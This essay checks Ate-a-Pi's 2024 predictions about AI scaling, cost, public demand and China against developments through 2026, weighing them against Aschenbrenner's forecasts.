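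Companies did keep building larger training systems. The largest had about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2022 and about 100,000 of the faster H100s in 2024. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was planned to have about 400,000 newer chips in 2026. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives roughly 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, 10²⁰ in 2024 and 10²¹ in 2026. That is about twelvefold growth every two years, or 3.5-fold a year.

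OpenAI did not always spend the extra compute on bigger training runs, though. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which improves a model after it has learned from its main body of data. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more total compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI also ran many experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale post-training productively.

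This gives some support to people who doubted that larger training runs alone would be enough, as Sutskever eventually did. It is weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner, who counted on better algorithms and "unhobbling" as well as compute.

The models improved a great deal anyway. In June 2024 Kerry Vaughan-Rowe, another critic Mowshowitz quoted, said that attempts to build AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) on GPT-4 had "accomplished nothing". By late 2026, agents were routinely doing software work that would take a skilled person many hours, and one was running a shop in San Francisco. The people behind the shop, from Andon Labs, discussed it on AI:AM, a live morning show Ate-a-Pi hosts with Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution.

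Progress did not stall soon after GPT-4, and nothing in Mowshowitz's summary shows that Ate-a-Pi expected it to. Aschenbrenner's forecast can't be judged yet, because his graph put AGI at the end of 2027.

### Cost

Aschenbrenner thought private investors would pay for a $100 billion cluster without help, but that a trillion-dollar cluster might need some government support. Ate-a-Pi expected cost to slow things down, but Mowshowitz's summary gives no size or start date for the slowdown, so the prediction is too vague to score.

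Up to 2026, cost did not visibly slow the growth of compute. Another twelvefold increase by 2028 would require training systems that draw about five gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, and might well take until 2030 instead. If Ate-a-Pi was right, delays of that kind should be the first sign.

AI revenue has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. He had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion. *How did Leopold do?* (Jamie Harris, 2026) called this the clearest miss. Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the essays' main predictions that month, then had Google's Gemini look for mistakes in two rounds. One reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two didn't seem that bad, especially with a few months left. That seems fair, and a check done mostly by a language model shouldn't settle a close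 call.

Low revenue doesn't stop construction as long as investors keep lending. The consulting firm Bain estimates that the industry needs $6 trillion of revenue in 2031 and is on course to fall $800 billion short, according to a published summary of The AI Daily Brief's October podcast episode *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026). That 13% shortfall is well within the error of a five-year forecast. It is more worrying that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of a $2 trillion backlog of orders at four large cloud companies, according to the same summary. If either lab ran short of money, the cloud companies would have much less reason to keep building.

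The subject has kept coming up on Ate-a-Pi's show. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), a highlights episode from August, has four parts, one of which is about who pays for the data centres.

### Whether people want it

Obviously, not everyone wants AI, and this was also true in 2024. The claim is interesting only if people's reluctance slows the technology down.

According to the summary of The AI Daily Brief, two-thirds of Americans use AI every week, but only 2.2% of households pay for it. So AI companies have more trouble getting people to pay for AI than getting them to use it. Employers may still pay on their behalf, and business customers who run models heavily already bring in a growing share of revenue.

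In June 2024 David Manheim argued that Aschenbrenner underestimated how slowly much of the economy would adopt AI. Mowshowitz thought this hardly mattered to the forecast, because a local grocery store that refuses to cut its costs won't hold back the labs if they use AI workers to speed up their own research. This is a good answer to the claim that slow customers will delay AGI, but a weaker one to the claim about cost, because the labs need customers to pay for their research.

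It also doesn't deal with people who object to the data centres themselves. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, described voters in the November 2026 US elections as having widely rejected data centre construction. The podcast's two hosts are critics of the industry, and voters who don't want a data centre nearby may be happy to use one elsewhere. But a lab can't train a larger model in a data centre that a town won't let it build. If Ate-a-Pi meant this sort of resistance, the point looks stronger now than it did in 2024.

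### The 15-month gap

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fifteen months before June 2024. If Ate-a-Pi's estimate referred to released models, it meant the best Chinese models had roughly caught up with the original GPT-4. Mowshowitz didn't record what Ate-a-Pi was measuring, and the estimated gap can easily change by several months depending on the test.

By 2026 the gap between released models seemed much shorter. A reader who graded Aschenbrenner's predictions that year put DeepSeek V4 and Qwen, two Chinese open models (models anyone can download), about three to six months behind the frontier. This is a rough estimate, because readers disagreed about how to score the essays' forecast on open models.

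Ate-a-Pi was describing 2024 with the 15-month figure, not predicting 2026, so none of this makes it wrong. Ate-a-Pi also judged more broadly whether China was close, and did better on that than Aschenbrenner, who expected open models to fall years behind and thought the United States could safely ignore them.

The gap between released models doesn't measure the gap between the labs. Suppose an American lab uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese lab releases its own at once. If the Chinese lab's releases are three months behind, the lab itself is seven months behind. Guests and hosts on Ate-a-Pi's show discussed this in August 2026, and The Cognitive Revolution listed the distance between the labs' internal models and everyone else's as one of that week's main themes. Outsiders can't calculate the real gap without knowing what each lab has in private, so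 nobody can say for certain whether 15 months was right.

### Chips and export controls

A search found no posts by Ate-a-Pi on Nvidia, export controls or DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap reasoning model startled American investors in January 2025. Chips are still relevant to the 15-month estimate, because American policy tries to keep China behind mainly by limiting its chip supply.

That policy has changed direction several times, and so has China's. In September 2025 Beijing barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. In his letter *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng took this as a sign that Chinese chips had become good enough for China to stop depending on American designs.

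In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* noted the unfortunate timing for a US attorney in Texas, who had announced that same morning that his office had intercepted $160 million worth of smuggled Nvidia chips, including H200s.

By the following June, US officials were worried that Chinese companies had used overseas subsidiaries to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the rules were meant to deny them (Stanciuc, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, 2026). Chinese developers could also rent time on chips in other countries' data centres. A US rule announced on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*,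 2026).

The export controls have so many leaks that it is hard to know how much they have held China back. Advanced chips have sometimes sold cheaply in Chinese wholesale markets, which could mean that smuggling is common or that demand is low.

### Theft and distillation

In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Ate-a-Pi thought China would not dare try "that hard" to steal the labs' secrets. Aschenbrenner thought Chinese spies could easily get into the labs and would try harder as the stakes rose. Mowshowitz agreed with him. The journalist Kelsey Piper found it outrageous to call worries about Chinese espionage racist, as Aschenbrenner says OpenAI did, but just as outrageous to start an arms race over them.

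Theft by individuals was already a known problem. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. But as of spring 2026, no public evidence had appeared that the Chinese state had hacked a lab to steal a frontier model or the methods for training one. This supports Ate-a-Pi's view only weakly, because a successful thief would keep quiet and the victim might never notice.

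Chinese companies could also learn from American models more easily through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires only access to the finished product. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with its models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, of the same thing. Distillation breaks the American companies' terms of use, but it doesn't give the copier the original model or the method used to train it.

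Ate-a-Pi may therefore have predicted China's behavior correctly but for the wrong reason. A country that can cheaply imitate a model a few months after its release has less need to steal it, whether or not it would dare to. Distillation would also partly explain why the gap between released models is short, and a lab that relies on it will find it hard to take the lead.

In November 2026 there were claims that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited a spy close to Nvidia's former chief executive. If true, they would suggest considerable daring, but they are only allegations and concern a chip company, not a lab.

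### Would Beijing race?

In the last of the claims about China, Ate-a-Pi thought that Beijing might clamp down on AI to defend the Communist Party's supremacy. This is the only one of those claims for which Mowshowitz preserved a reason. A party that censors private messages could well feel threatened by a machine smarter than its officials and by any company that owned one.

Aschenbrenner started from the same facts about the party and reached the opposite conclusion. He expected Beijing to understand the stakes soon, do everything it could to win, and care far more about winning than about safety. The party's wish for control can support either view. A government with a superintelligence would have little to fear from its own citizens, which is a strong reason to build one.

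China already controlled what its AI systems could tell the public when Ate-a-Pi wrote. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The rules haven't stopped Chinese labs from making their models more capable.

More recent policy is harder to interpret. *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Beijing published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export control list. They range from chip designs to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the final rules covered open models, they could end the free release of Chinese models. But the draft restricts foreigners' access, and a government would be unlikely to guard a technology that it wanted to suppress. Beijing seems to think its AI is valuable enough that others would want to steal it.

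The ban on buying Nvidia chips is better evidence that Beijing was not racing in Aschenbrenner's sense. A government that expected superintelligence within two years would probably have taken every chip it could get and worried about its own chip industry later. Beijing has also shown little public sign of pushing its labs toward ever-larger training runs.

So far, China has neither clamped down on AI development nor joined the all-out race that Aschenbrenner described. Ate-a-Pi said only that China might clamp down, which remains possible.

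### AI risk

A search found no post in which Ate-a-Pi gives an opinion on whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and none criticising doomers or accelerationists.

The nearest thing to a statement of Ate-a-Pi's position is on the AI:AM website, which says Ate-a-Pi "leans toward deployment" and the economic upside, while Labenz leans toward research, safety and the risks of rapid gains in capability. This promotional description contrasts the two hosts to make the show sound lively, and a person can want AI in wide use and still think it dangerous. Ate-a-Pi's other known programme, a podcast called Emergent Behavior, fits the description fairly well. According to The Cognitive Revolution, one guest was Prophetic, a company working on lucid dreaming.

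The site also advertises the show as "Built for the AI takeoff" and includes a complaint that the people with the most accurate picture of what is coming can't speak openly about it. This sounds more confident about fast progress than Ate-a-Pi did in June 2024, when Ate-a-Pi had doubts about scaling. But advertising copy for a show with two hosts is weak evidence that either has changed their mind.

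Ate-a-Pi discusses AI risk. In the first episode that The Cognitive Revolution carried, the two hosts talked about the public's reaction to existential risk, the possibility of AI destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026), from the week of 22 June, covered whether AI models might be conscious and gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover, as they hand more work and decisions to machines. The published notes list the topics but not what Ate-a-Pi said about them.

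Aschenbrenner objected to an international halt because he thought China would never agree to one. But if Beijing has its own reasons to restrict AI, as Ate-a-Pi suggested in the 2024 reply, an agreement is easier to imagine. Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, thought a reckless race was far from inevitable, and expected that frightened leaders on both sides might come to feel they were "all riding the same tiger". Mowshowitz was more pessimistic, putting the chance that no good deal existed at about 60%, or 80% after allowing for governments failing to recognise one. Beijing could also restrict AI at home while refusing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

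Ate-a-Pi's doubts about scaling and cost say even less about risk, since Bensinger wanted a halt even if superintelligence was 15 years away.
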